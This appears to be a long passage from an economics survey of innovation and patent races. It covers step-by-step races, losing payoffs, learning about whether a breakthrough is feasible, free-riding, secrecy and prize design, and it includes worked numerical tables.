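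More generally, the firms advance fast when they are level and not too far from the end, and a firm that falls two or more units behind quits. If they start level a long way from the end, a burst of costly research eventually leaves only one firm in the race, and the spending uses up the expected profit from the prize.

The sooner firms see each other's work, the smaller the lead needed to make a rival quit. If they see it immediately, a tiny lead again decides the race. Secrecy can therefore keep a race competitive, but only between firms that are almost level.

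### Who works hardest

In the models so far, a firm that falls too far behind stops. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines luck with effort that firms can adjust gradually. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows.

In his thesis, Vickers had calculated the firms' efforts in a three-step race. Working at a given rate costs a firm half the square of that rate per year, and there is no discounting. The table gives a firm's rate as a fraction of the prize.

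| | Rival needs 1 step | Rival needs 2 steps | Rival needs 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm needs 1 step | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Firm needs 2 steps | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Firm needs 3 steps | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Suppose one firm needs one more step to win and the other needs two. The leader's rate is 0.38 and the follower's is 0.25. If the follower catches up, both rates rise to 0.67. The leader has about an 80% chance of winning, compared with 75% in the earlier example, where both firms worked at the same fixed rate and the follower stayed in the race.

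With these costs, a firm's rate equals what it would gain by completing its next step. If the prize is 1, the race is worth 0.62 to the leader, 0.08 to the follower and 0.33 to each firm when they are level. The leader gains 0.38 by finishing, while the follower gains only 0.25 by drawing level. Drawing level is worth relatively little because the most expensive part of the race begins then.

In the unpublished paper *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) gives the same explanation for a different contest, in which each player is ahead, behind or level in every period. A follower that catches up has to work harder afterwards, whereas a leader that keeps its lead avoids this extra work. In the last period there is no later effort to avoid, so the leader and the follower work equally hard. Level players work harder than either in every period, because their effort both wins them a lead and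 prevents the rival from getting one.

A firm with a large lead can relax. When its rival needs three more steps, a firm with one step left works at a rate of only 0.17, while a firm with two steps left works at 0.31. The leader slows down most sharply in a tug-of-war, where a firm wins by getting a fixed number of steps ahead. In Vickers's version, a firm that is two steps ahead works half as hard as it does when the firms are level, and its rival works an eighth as hard. The leader has a 67% chance of taking the next step when it is one step ahead, 80% when it is two ahead and 89% when it is three ahead.

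The follower in these models slows down but never quits, because a very small effort costs almost nothing. But in the two-step example, a firm has to pay the full running cost or leave. A follower's decision to quit therefore depends partly on whether it can keep a cheap, slow programme going.

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-step race. The leader does more research, and both firms speed up if the follower catches up. *Racing Under Uncertainty* finds that laggards are similarly discouraged when progress is continuous rather than divided into steps. Real people fit the prediction less well in a laboratory test by Zizzo (2002), *Racing with uncertainty*, where leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

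### More than two racers

Extra rivals make it harder for a laggard to stay in the race. In the two-step example, if a firm needs two steps and $m$ rivals need one each, its chance of winning is $1/(m+1)^2$, and it stays only if $\lambda V/f$ exceeds $m+2$. This threshold rises from 3 with one rival ahead to 4 with two.

If three firms start with a ratio of 3.5, all three continue after one completes its first step. When a second firm does so, the third quits. Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-player race*, prove a similar result for a series of battles in which the first player to win a given number wins the race. Once any two players have won one battle each, the others stop making any effort, and the race continues between those two.

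The number of firms that enter such a race can therefore be a poor guide to how many are still competing later. In a race with visible steps, an additional firm may contribute only to the first step, whereas in the 1979 and 1980 models it adds to the total rate of discovery until the breakthrough.

### Gambling to catch up

A laggard may also try a different kind of research. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies two racers who choose between steady progress and a risky approach that may move them far forward or set them back. Only whoever is ahead can make the breakthrough, which arrives at a constant rate, and both racers pay a running cost while they stay in the race.

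The follower always takes the risky approach, even if it yields much less progress on average than the steady one. A steady follower would never close the gap with a steady leader, and a follower that falls further behind loses little because it can quit. It quits once the gap reaches a certain size, which is larger when the prize is larger relative to the running cost. As the risk disappears, that size shrinks to zero, so a tiny lead again decides the race.

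The leader takes the steady approach if the risky one is slower on average. If the risky approach is somewhat faster on average, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to giving up, since one lucky jump would then make the follower quit. If the risky approach is much faster, both racers use it throughout.

A higher arrival rate makes the prize more attractive to the follower relative to the cost of waiting, but leaves less time to catch up. Liu finds that as the arrival rate rises, the gap at which the follower quits widens and then narrows.

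### How much of the prize the racers spend

When laggards slow down or quit, the racers spend less than they would if the contest stayed close. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare total spending with the prize in two-player contests made up of many battles. They find that spending always stays below the prize if the contest can end after a finite number of battles. The size of the gap depends on whether an early win continues to matter.

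Suppose each player's chance of winning a battle equals their share of the total effort in that battle. Two players together spend half the prize in a single-battle contest and 64% of it in a best-of-three contest. The winner of the first battle has more to gain from the second than the loser does, and wins it with probability 3/4.

Deng and colleagues show that in a best-of contest or a tug-of-war, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, no matter how many battles are added. An early win counts as much as a late one, so a player can build a lead that discourages the other almost completely.

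Total spending can come close to the value of the prize if leads are easy to reverse. In one of their examples, a player must win a given number of battles in a row. If that number is two, the loser of the first battle has a 1/3 chance of winning the next and taking the lead. Total spending is then 68% of the prize, and it approaches 100% as the required number of wins grows. Spending can also get this high in a tug-of-war if chance sometimes returns both players to the starting position. In general, spending comes close to the full prize only if the leader still has a strong reason to finish and the follower always has a good chance of taking the lead.

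*Multibattle Contests*, by Konrad and Kovenock, models a two-player race in which whoever makes more effort in a battle always wins it, and may also receive a prize for it. When battles carry their own prizes, even a large lead doesn't fully discourage the player who is behind, and total effort can exceed the overall prize by a factor that grows in proportion to the maximum number of battles.

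## When losing pays or hurts (1987–1989)

In most of the models so far, the losing payoff, $L$, is zero. In the late 1980s several economists studied contests in which losers gain or suffer from a rival's success. If $L is high enough, each racer would rather wait for a rival to do the work. If it is very low, firms may race for a prize that isn't worth its cost.

### Races and waiting games

In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) modelled two firms competing to develop an innovation that may later spread through licensing or imitation. They found that the usual conclusions about R&D may not hold when the losing firm also benefits from the discovery. For example, industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

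Sometimes the mere news of a discovery helps the losers. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of the transistor, which Bell Laboratories discovered in December 1947. By one estimate, about 25 organisations could have made one at the time if they had known it was possible. Bell kept the discovery secret for about seven months, during which it filed its first patent application.

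Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, defines a waiting game as a contest in which each firm prefers the others to move first. Dasgupta (1988) had already treated races and waiting games together in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*.

Science avoids a waiting game by giving nearly all the credit to whoever is first. Barba Navaretti and colleagues explain that prizes for second place are impractical because nobody can check how hard a scientist worked, and a loser can copy a result once it is public and claim to have been close behind. A fixed fee for taking part would weaken the incentive to work. Since scientists also need an income when they lose, they typically receive a salary and a bonus for being first. They get the salary whether they win or lose, so it isn't part of the losing payoff.

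For firms, the cost of imitation can determine whether it is better to launch first or second. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) models two firms that each choose when to launch a new product. Demand is uncertain, but development itself involves no luck. Both firms hold back in the hope of being second if imitation costs less than a critical amount, and hurry to be first if it costs more. Their combined expected value is highest exactly at the critical cost, where they lose nothing to delay or haste.

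Firms are more likely to wait when demand grows fast and fluctuates a lot, because they then gain more by keeping their options open. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite evidence from many countries that stronger patent protection brings new drugs to market sooner. This fits their model, although the evidence concerns drug launches rather than discovery.

### The work-or-shirk rule

In a breakthrough race, a simple rule shows when a racer should work. Suppose a racer can choose any arrival rate $x$ up to a maximum and pays a running cost of $cx$ per year until somebody wins. Here $c$ is the running cost per unit of arrival rate. A racer working alone at rate $x$ takes $1/x$ years on average, so it expects to pay $c$ in total, however fast it works. If the rivals' total rate is $R$, the race is worth

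$$W(x)=\frac{x(V-c)+RL}{r+R+x}$$

to the racer, where $V$ is the prize and $r$ the discount rate. If it shirks completely, it gets $S=RL/(r+R)$, the discounted value of waiting for a rival to win. The formula for $W$ is then a weighted average:

$$W(x)=\frac{x}{r+R+x}\,(V-c)+\frac{r+R}{r+R+x}\,S.$$

Working harder puts more weight on $V-c$ and less on $S$. The racer should therefore work as hard as it can if $V-c$ is larger than $S$, and not at all if it is smaller. Multiplying both by $r+R$ and rearranging gives the rule: work if

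$$r(V-c)+R(V-c-L)>0.$$

The first term compares success with leaving things as they are, and the second compares it with a rival's success. The second comparison counts more when rivals are more active.

If losers get nothing, the rule reduces to $V/c>1$, so the number of rivals doesn't matter. In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, an extra rival changes each firm's effort because each increase in speed costs more than the last. In this model, each unit of speed costs the same up to the maximum, so if the prize exceeds $c$, a new racer adds its full rate to the total.

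With other losing payoffs, four cases are possible.

| | $L$ is below $V-c$ | $L$ is above $V-c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prize above $c$ | Always work | Work only if $R$ is below $\dfrac{r(V-c)}{L-(V-c)}$ |
| Prize below $c$ | Work only if $R$ is above $\dfrac{r(c-V)}{(V-c)-L}$ | Never work |

In two of the cases, a racer's choice depends on how much effort its rivals put in. If they put in enough, it stops racing when losing brings a large benefit and starts when losing does serious harm.

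### When losing pays

Suppose the prize is 10, the running cost is 4 per unit of arrival rate, and each loser gets 8, perhaps because imitation is easy. The discount rate is 0.05 and no racer's arrival rate can exceed 0.1. Winning is worth 6 after costs, less than the 8 from losing, so each racer would prefer that a rival win. But waiting for a rival delays the payoff, and by the rule a racer works as long as its rivals' total rate is below 0.15.

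With two racers, each faces a rate of at most 0.1 from its rival, so both work fully. If three racers all worked fully, each would face a combined rate of 0.2 from its rivals and prefer to shirk. In the symmetric equilibrium, each works at 0.075, so its rivals' rates total exactly 0.15 and no racer gains by working more or less. The table extends this to five racers.

| Racers | Rate of each | Total rate | Mean wait | Value to each | Value to each if all worked fully |
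|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 years | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 4.4 years | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 years | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.0375 | 0.1875 | 5.3 years | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The third racer still brings the breakthrough forward, but the fourth and fifth delay it. As more join, the total rate falls towards 0.15 and the mean wait rises towards 6.7 years. In Loury's model each firm also slows down as rivals join, but the total rate keeps rising. The racers here free-ride even though they know the breakthrough is possible and have nothing to learn from one another's failures.

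The delay depends on all the racers behaving alike. With five racers, there are also equilibria in which two work fully and three shirk. Each worker faces a rate of only 0.1 from its rivals, so it keeps working, while each shirker faces 0.2 and keeps shirking. The total rate is 0.2, the same as without the three shirkers, so the extra racers neither speed up nor delay the breakthrough. Each shirker expects 6.4 and each worker 5.6. Any two of the five could be the workers, and everyone would rather be one of the shirkers, so the racers may find it hard to settle who works.

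Patient racers free-ride more. The limit of 0.15 is three times the discount rate, so at a discount rate of 0.01 it falls to 0.03. A single racer would still work at 0.1 and take ten years on average. Two racers would each work at 0.03 in the symmetric equilibrium, and the average wait would rise to almost 17 years, so even the first rival would delay the breakthrough.

A modest licence fee can solve the problem by moving money from the losers to the winner. Suppose the discount rate is again 0.05 and each loser pays the winner 0.25. With five racers, the prize rises to 11 and the losing payoff falls to 7.75, which is enough to make every racer work fully even if the other four do. The mean wait drops from 5.3 years to two, and each racer's expected payoff rises from 6.0 to 6.9. Losing is still worth more than winning after costs, but the difference is too small to justify waiting.

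### The profit incentive and the competitive threat

In *Strategic R&D Policy* (1989), Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph extended Lee and Wilde's model to show how two forces determine the outcome of a patent race between two firms or countries. The profit incentive is what a firm gains by innovating compared with its present position, and the competitive threat is the difference between winning and losing to a rival. The work-or-shirk rule has a separate term for each force.

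With Lee and Wilde's rising costs, the forces change how fast a firm works and not only whether it works. Let a rate of $\lambda$ cost $b\lambda^2/2$ per year, where $b$ sets the price of speed. With a losing payoff, a firm's best rate satisfies

$$\frac{b\lambda^2}{2}+b(r+R)\lambda=rV+R(V-L).$$

A firm with no rival responds only to the profit incentive, while a firm with an extremely fast rival responds only to the competitive threat, and its best rate approaches $(V-L)/b$. The table uses a prize of 10, a discount rate of 0.05 and $b=40$.

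| Losing payoff | Rate with no rival | Rate against an extremely fast rival | Equilibrium rate of each of two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A firm speeds up in response to a faster rival if the rate in the third column is higher than that in the second, and otherwise slows down. In this example, firms slow down once the payoff for losing exceeds about 5.4. Lee and Wilde's finding that an extra rival makes each firm work harder therefore doesn't hold when losers benefit enough.

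Beath and colleagues apply their analysis to research subsidies. Subsidising one of the two firms speeds it up, but the effect on the other firm depends on which force is stronger. With a losing payoff of 8, the unsubsidised firm slows down, so the extra research by the subsidised firm partly replaces research by its rival. With a losing payoff of 0 or −10, the unsubsidised firm speeds up, so a country that subsidises its own firm to get ahead also leads the competitor to work faster.

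### When losing hurts

Suppose each of two firms earns 0.5 a year from an existing product that a rival's breakthrough would make worthless. At a discount rate of 0.05, this income is worth 10, so the losing payoff is −10. The prize, the winner's gain on top of its present income, is also 10. The running cost is now 12 per unit of arrival rate, and the maximum rate is again 0.1. A firm with no active rival has no reason to start, because it would expect to spend more than the prize is worth.

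But under the rule, a firm should work as soon as its rivals' total rate exceeds 0.0125, an eighth of one racer's maximum. The table shows a firm's expected payoff compared with what it would get if neither firm ever raced.

| | Rival stays out | Rival races at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | −6.7 |
| Firm races at full speed | −1.3 | −4.8 |

The firm does better to stay out if its rival stays out and to race if its rival races, since racing then gives it an even chance of winning instead of the certain loss of its business. There are thus two stable equilibria, one in which neither firm races and one in which both do. When both race, each expects to lose 4.8 on a project that neither would have started alone. A third equilibrium, in which both work at 0.0125, is unstable because the slightest increase by one firm would lead the other to work at full speed.

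Here racing is a firm's best choice only if its rival races, so two firms that have agreed to stay out have no reason to break the agreement as long as each trusts the other to keep it. This is different from a prisoner's dilemma, where trust wouldn't be enough because each firm would do better by racing whatever its rival did, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

The firms may still not trust each other to stay out. If they have to choose once, without seeing each other's choice, a firm should race if it thinks its rival is more than 42% likely to race. Staying out is safer if each can see the other start and respond at once, because a firm that starts first then expects to lose 4.8 instead of 1.3. Secrecy therefore makes the equilibrium in which both stay out harder to keep, even when neither firm wants to race.

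If all the firms race, each also expects to lose more when there are more of them: 6.3 with three firms and 7.6 with five. Whatever the number of firms, one working at just over an eighth of its maximum is enough to make all the others race.

A small change in costs can turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose subsidies lower both firms' running cost from 12 to 9 per unit of arrival rate. The prize now exceeds the cost, so each firm races whatever the other does. Both expect to lose 3.6, whereas without the subsidies they might both have stayed out and lost nothing. Even a subsidy to one firm would start the race, since that firm would work at full speed and its rival would have to respond.

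### What losers should receive

In the example above, the outcome where neither firm races is also the best one for the two firms together. A breakthrough would only move 10 from one to the other, and they would have to pay for the research. Customers might still gain from a better product. If the winner had to compensate the loser in full, the payoff from losing would rise from −10 to 0 and the prize would fall from 10 to 0. Neither firm would then have a reason to race, whatever it expected the other to do.

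*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* proves more generally that racers do the amount of research that is best for all of them together exactly when a rival's breakthrough leaves a loser no better or worse off than before. If losing leaves them better off, they give up too early, and if it leaves them worse off, they go on too long. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the winner's reward or the number of racers, but when it fails, extra racers make the error larger.

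The winner's reward doesn't matter because each racer already weighs it against the cost of research, as a planner would. A racer ignores only the effect of its success on the others, so if that effect is zero, it chooses the same effort as the planner. This result relies on every racer getting the same return from effort. If some racers are better at research than others, no single sharing rule of this kind works.

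In this model, the best contract pays the losers just enough to replace the income they earned from the old technology, which the breakthrough ends. Giving everything to the winner is inefficient because it leaves the losers without that income, and equal sharing is inefficient because it rewards those who waited as much as the one who succeeded. The best contract still works if the racers can't observe one another's effort, provided that everyone can see who won.

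## Races to a breakthrough that may be impossible (1991–2026)

In the earlier models, the breakthrough eventually comes if somebody keeps working. But a drug may not work and a physical effect may not exist, so a long run of failures can be a reason to give up. In Reinganum's model, firms abandoned their project on a fixed date, which she interpreted as the point when they became convinced that the innovation was infeasible. Since 1991, economists have modelled how racers reach that conclusion. In these newer models, one racer's failures also discourage the others, so adding racers doesn't have the same effect as in the earlier models.

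### How failure lowers belief

Suppose the breakthrough may be impossible, and every racer starts out believing it is possible with probability $p_0$. If it is possible, each racer has an arrival rate as before; otherwise, no amount of effort will produce it. Total search, $S$, is the racers' combined rate added up over time, so five racers, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, complete a total search of 1 in two years.

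If the breakthrough is possible, a total search of $S$ misses it with probability $e^{-S}$. If it is impossible, the search is certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the racers' belief $p$ after a search without success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-S}.$$

The odds that the breakthrough is possible halve each time fruitless search adds 0.69 to the cumulative hazard (the rate of success, if the breakthrough is possible, summed over time). Past failures now make success less likely, so waiting is no longer memoryless.

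Let $c$ again be the running cost per unit of arrival rate. A racer working at rate $x$ for a short time $dt$ pays $cx\,dt$ and wins the prize $V$ with probability $px\,dt$. It should work while $pV$ exceeds $c$ and quit when its belief falls to $c/V$. It has no reason to go on a little longer in order to learn more, because further failure would only make the project look worse. Putting this belief into the odds formula gives the total search before everyone quits:

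$$S=\ln\left[\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{V}{c}-1\right)\right].$$

If the starting belief is 0.5 and the prize is five times the cost, the racers quit at a belief of 0.2, after a total search of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. One racer with a rate of 0.1 takes 13.9 years to search that much, and five take 2.8 years. In both cases the chance of success is 37.5%, and there is a 12.5% chance that the racers give up on a breakthrough that was possible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) proves that the chance of success in such a race doesn't depend on the number of racers, since more racers do the same total search in less time.

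A larger prize leads to more search. Doubling the prize in the example lowers the quitting belief to 0.1, increases the total search to 2.20 and raises the chance of success to 44%.

The racers also stop at the right time if the prize equals the discovery's full social value, since a planner would weigh the same expected gain against the same cost. The excess effort in Loury's model doesn't arise here because searching faster costs no more in total. These results assume that everyone learns immediately when somebody succeeds, that losers get nothing, and that each unit of speed costs the same.

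### More effort early, less effort later

When each increase in research speed costs more than the last, as in Lee and Wilde's model, doubt that the breakthrough is possible slows firms down well before they quit. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that each firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals, at any given level of belief that the breakthrough is possible. They also found that failed attempts accumulate faster with more firms, so this belief drops sooner.

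In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain showed that in a similar race without discounting, each firm's rate is Lee and Wilde's rate multiplied by the current belief that the breakthrough is possible. The table applies this formula to a prize of 10, a starting belief of 0.5 and a running cost of $20\lambda^2$ per year for a rate of $\lambda$.

| Time without success | Rate of each of two firms | Rate of each of five firms |
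|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| 1.6 years | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 10 years | 0.040 | 0.021 |

After ten years, belief that the breakthrough is possible has fallen to 0.24 with two firms and to 0.09 with five. Each firm in the five-firm race now works about half as hard as each firm in the two-firm race, although the five together still work slightly harder than the two. Someone who compared research budgets with the number of firms could therefore find a positive or a negative relationship, depending on how long the races had been running.

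If entry is free and unlimited, Hussain's race ends instantly, because so many firms try at once that if none succeeds immediately, all of them conclude that the breakthrough is impossible. An entry fee limits the number of firms, and fewer enter when the breakthrough may be impossible than when it is certain to come eventually. If the fee is a tenth of the prize, five firms can enter when they know that the breakthrough is possible, but only three when they think there is a 50% chance that it is.

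Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced in Utah that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to Hussain, they hadn't repeated the experiment because they feared that a rival team in Italy was about to make the discovery. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, but most failed, and research declined to a low but steady level.

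The model reproduces the burst and the decline, but its explanation of the steady level is weak. Like Reinganum's firms, Hussain's discount their costs but not the prize, so the cost of research keeps falling relative to the prize. Without discounting, effort in the model falls towards zero. Firms that also had to pay a fixed running cost would eventually quit, as they can in Malueg and Tsutsui's model.

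In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) observed that when a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm falls behind but also learns that the project may be easier than it feared.

In a version of the earlier two-step race, both firms still work at the same fixed rate to the end, and completing the first step proves that the whole project is possible. If the firms initially put the chance that it is possible at 30%, each starts with a 15% chance of winning. When one firm completes the first step, the other's chance of winning rises to 25%. The laggard's chance rises whenever it initially thought the project less than 50% likely to be possible. A lead that would make a rival quit in a race with visible progress can therefore encourage it instead.

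*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) also studies a two-stage race in which firms are unsure whether the project is viable. It finds that firms give up on products of fairly low value at the same level of doubt as a planner would, but may give up too early on more valuable ones.

### Free-riding on other people's experiments

The loser of a race often gains from learning that something works. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models players who each divide their effort between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that is either better for everyone or worthless for everyone. The players see each other's results. For example, several health authorities may be deciding how many patients should get a new drug. The first success shows all of them that the drug works, and they all adopt it.

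In the terms used here, the losing payoff $L$ is positive. A breakthrough is worth $V+(n-1)L$ to a group of $n$ players, so the group should continue until its belief falls to $c/(V+(n-1)L)$. However, Keller and colleagues find that in the symmetric equilibrium all players give up at $c/V$, the same belief at which a single player would.

With five racers, a prize of 10, a cost of 2 and a losing payoff of 5, the group should continue until its belief that the breakthrough is possible falls to 0.067. Starting from a belief of 0.5, this would give it a 46% chance of success. The racers instead stop at 0.2, which gives them the same 37.5% chance as before. They also slow down before they stop, because a racer close to quitting expects almost no profit from its own work and would rather let the others search. Free-riding can therefore prevent the breakthrough altogether, whereas it only delays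 a breakthrough that everyone knows is possible.

In Keller and colleagues' model, players don't search for longer to encourage the others, because only a breakthrough can revive the others' interest, and a player who has just made one has nothing left to learn from them.

Taking turns helps the players share the burden of searching. If they change roles a limited number of times, somebody has the last turn and won't search beyond the point where a lone player would stop. The total search is then the same as in the symmetric equilibrium, but they can complete it faster. If they take ever smaller turns with no last one, they can search almost as much as the group should, though it still takes them longer than it should. Each player does its share of the searching because otherwise the others' belief won't fall far enough for them to begin their next turn.

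Free-riding also occurs when team members can't see how hard the others work. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team that shares the reward from a project that may never succeed. The members work too little and put work off. Their effort falls as time passes without success but never stops, and larger teams take longer to succeed. In this model, a deadline helps because it limits how long anyone can wait for the others to do the work, but better monitoring may not help.

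The previous section's rule for what losers should receive also holds when the breakthrough may be impossible. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* adds a solution for cases where nobody can tell which team member made the breakthrough. The team can divide the credit according to how hard each member was working when the breakthrough happened, without knowing who did what earlier.

### What racers hide

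Competing firms have good reason to hide what they know. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007) models two firms racing for a winner-take-all prize. Neither knows the arrival rate of the breakthrough, but each starts with some private evidence about it. Each firm then works at a fixed intensity until it quits for good or one of them wins. A firm can't see its rival's evidence, but it can see whether the rival is still in the race.

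Suppose the project has an even chance of being good, and each firm has run a private test that is right 80% of the time. A firm with a favourable result puts the chance that the project is good at 80%. That would rise to 94% if the firm knew its rival's result was also favourable, and fall to 50% if it knew the rival's result was unfavourable. While the rival stays in the race, the firm has reason to think the rival's evidence is favourable, but it learns otherwise when the rival leaves.

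If the firms have similar evidence, each may therefore stay because the other does. When one leaves, the other follows immediately and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. It distinguishes such a race from a war of attrition, in which players use up resources to stay in and the last one left wins. A rival's persistence in a war of attrition is bad news because it suggests that the contest is lost, whereas in a race it suggests that the project is promising, and the rival may still lose.

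If two firms' evidence differs widely, the more pessimistic firm quits and the other continues alone, even though their combined evidence would justify continuing. If they shared their evidence, they would search side by side and stop at the same time. Moscarini and Squintani conclude that competing firms do too little research on average if delay is costly enough. This holds even when the winner receives the full social value of the discovery, whereas in Loury's model firms do too much research in that case.

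Firms also hide their failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that begin on a risky line of research and can switch to a safe one with a smaller prize. The risky line eventually leads to either a valuable discovery or proof that it is a dead end. Successes become public, for instance through patents, but a firm that finds a dead end switches to the safe line without telling its rival.

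The rival may then waste years on a line that somebody has already ruled out. Silence also makes it suspicious, and it may abandon the risky line even though the line is good. If a firm has heard nothing after $t$ years, either its rival has found nothing, or the rival has found a dead end and hasn't yet succeeded on the safe line. With $a$ as the rival's arrival rate, the firm's belief that the risky line is good is

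$$\frac{p_0}{1+(1-p_0)\,a\,t}.$$

Suppose a firm starts with a belief of 0.5 that the risky line can succeed, and its rival reaches outcomes on that line at a rate of 0.2 a year. The firm's belief falls to 0.33 after five years of silence from the rival and to 0.25 after ten. The firm learns nothing from its own lack of results, because good and bad outcomes arrive equally fast in this model. Silence from a fast rival is stronger evidence of a dead end than silence from a slow one, so the slower firm gives up first. If the rival announces a success on the safe line before then, the firm immediately knows that the risky line is a dead end.

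If the firms shared their results, they would make neither mistake. Both would work on the risky line until one reached an outcome, then move to the safe line together. But a firm prefers secrecy if the safe line has any value, because a misinformed rival leaves it to work there alone for longer. Akcigit and Liu suggest that a third party could collect payments from the firms in advance and use them to reward anyone who reports a dead end.

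A firm may also conceal a discovery that would help it finish the race. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that know the final breakthrough is possible. Each can work towards it with an old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret. If it patents, the rival learns of the discovery and may stop looking for the faster technology and hurry to reach the breakthrough with the old one. That gives the rival a better chance of winning without a licence, so it will pay less for one.

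Some arithmetic with their payoffs suggests why a large prize favours secrecy. Suppose each firm makes the final breakthrough at a rate of 0.4 a year with the new technology or 0.1 with the old, and has a running cost of 0.5 a year. A licence shortens the expected race from 2 years to 1.25 and saves the two firms a total of 0.75. This saving doesn't depend on the size of the prize, because the firms win only one prize between them either way. But if the patent raises the rival's chance of winning even without a licence, the patent holder's expected loss grows with the prize.

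The patent holder's decision also depends on the law. Some legal systems let a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently, even after a rival patents it. If that protection is weak, secrecy is risky because the rival may patent the technology first. Kim and Poggi find that when the protection is strong, firms share the new technology if the prize is moderate but conceal it if the prize is very large, and that this concealment slows the breakthrough.

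### When a sponsor should hide successes

Halac and colleagues ask how a sponsor should divide a fixed prize, and what it should tell the contestants, to maximize the chance of a breakthrough that may be impossible. The sponsor needs only one success.

If the sponsor gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed and announces the success at once, the result is the race in the opening example, which has a 37.5% chance of success. Changing only one of these rules doesn't help. If the sponsor keeps successes secret but still gives everything to the winner, contestants worry that someone has already won. If it announces successes but divides the prize among all who succeed before the deadline, contestants may wait for someone else to show that the breakthrough is possible and then work for a share.

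The sponsor can improve the chance of success by changing both rules, so that it says nothing until the deadline and then divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded. Each contestant then sees only its own failures, so its belief that the breakthrough is possible falls more slowly. If somebody else has already succeeded, the breakthrough is certainly possible, and the contestant can still earn a share. With two contestants, this arrangement gives a better chance of success if half the prize is worth more than $c$, the cost per unit of arrival rate. With more contestants, it is enough that an equal share exceeds $c$.

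The table applies Halac and colleagues' formula to the opening example, where the starting belief is 0.5 and the prize is five times $c$.

| Contestants | Chance of success, winner takes all with open news | Chance of success, equal shares with hidden successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 44.1% |

Extra contestants enlarge the search in this case, but they don't always do so. In an example by Halac and colleagues with a starting belief of 0.9 and the same prize-to-cost ratio, the chance of success is highest with four contestants and declines as more join.

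When the prize is small relative to the cost, a winner-take-all contest with public successes works better than one with hidden successes and equal shares. If the starting belief is 0.8 and the prize is only 1.5 times $c$, two contestants have a 40% chance of success under the first design and a 33% chance under the second. When the prize is more than twice $c$ but an equal share is worth less than $c$, the sponsor may do best to start with the first design and switch to the second if nobody has succeeded by a certain date.

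A contestant who succeeds in a hidden contest could undermine it by telling the others, but has no reason to if an equal share is worth more than $c$, because the news would encourage them to keep working and claim part of the prize. In many contests, it also couldn't prove its success without revealing the solution. Halac and colleagues mention the prize Netflix offered in 2006 for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations, where a contestant would probably have had to reveal its algorithm.

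Hidden contests have drawbacks that these percentages don't include. Contestants keep working after the sponsor has what it needs, and the sponsor can't use the discovery before the deadline without revealing it. If the prize equals the full social value of the breakthrough, open winner-take-all rules are efficient, and the extra search caused by hiding successes is wasteful. Hiding them makes more sense when the breakthrough is worth far more than the sponsor can pay, which may be true of some medical and scientific discoveries.

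### Results that arrive late

Researchers often wait years to learn whether their work has succeeded. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, show that such delays can make investment stop and start again. In their model, many investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much to invest. An investment produces a result only after a fixed delay, and the first investor to succeed wins the whole prize.

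If results come immediately, everyone invests fully until their belief that the breakthrough is possible falls to the quitting point, and then investment ends for good. With a delay, an investor also has to consider that earlier investments whose results are still unknown might succeed first. The decision to invest therefore depends on the belief that the breakthrough is possible multiplied by the chance that, if it is, none of the pending investments will succeed.

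In one of their examples, results take one unit of time, say a year, to arrive. The starting belief is 0.4, full investment has an arrival rate of 0.7 a year, and investing isn't worthwhile below a belief of about 0.29. Everyone invests fully for the first 0.48 years. By then so many results are pending that everyone stops investing until they begin to arrive. As the first failures come in, belief falls, but so does the danger that somebody has already won. Investment resumes at 40% of the maximum, falls to 32% before the next pause, and then resumes at only 13%. With a starting belief of 0.9, investment stays at the maximum for an initial period and then declines gradually, without pauses.

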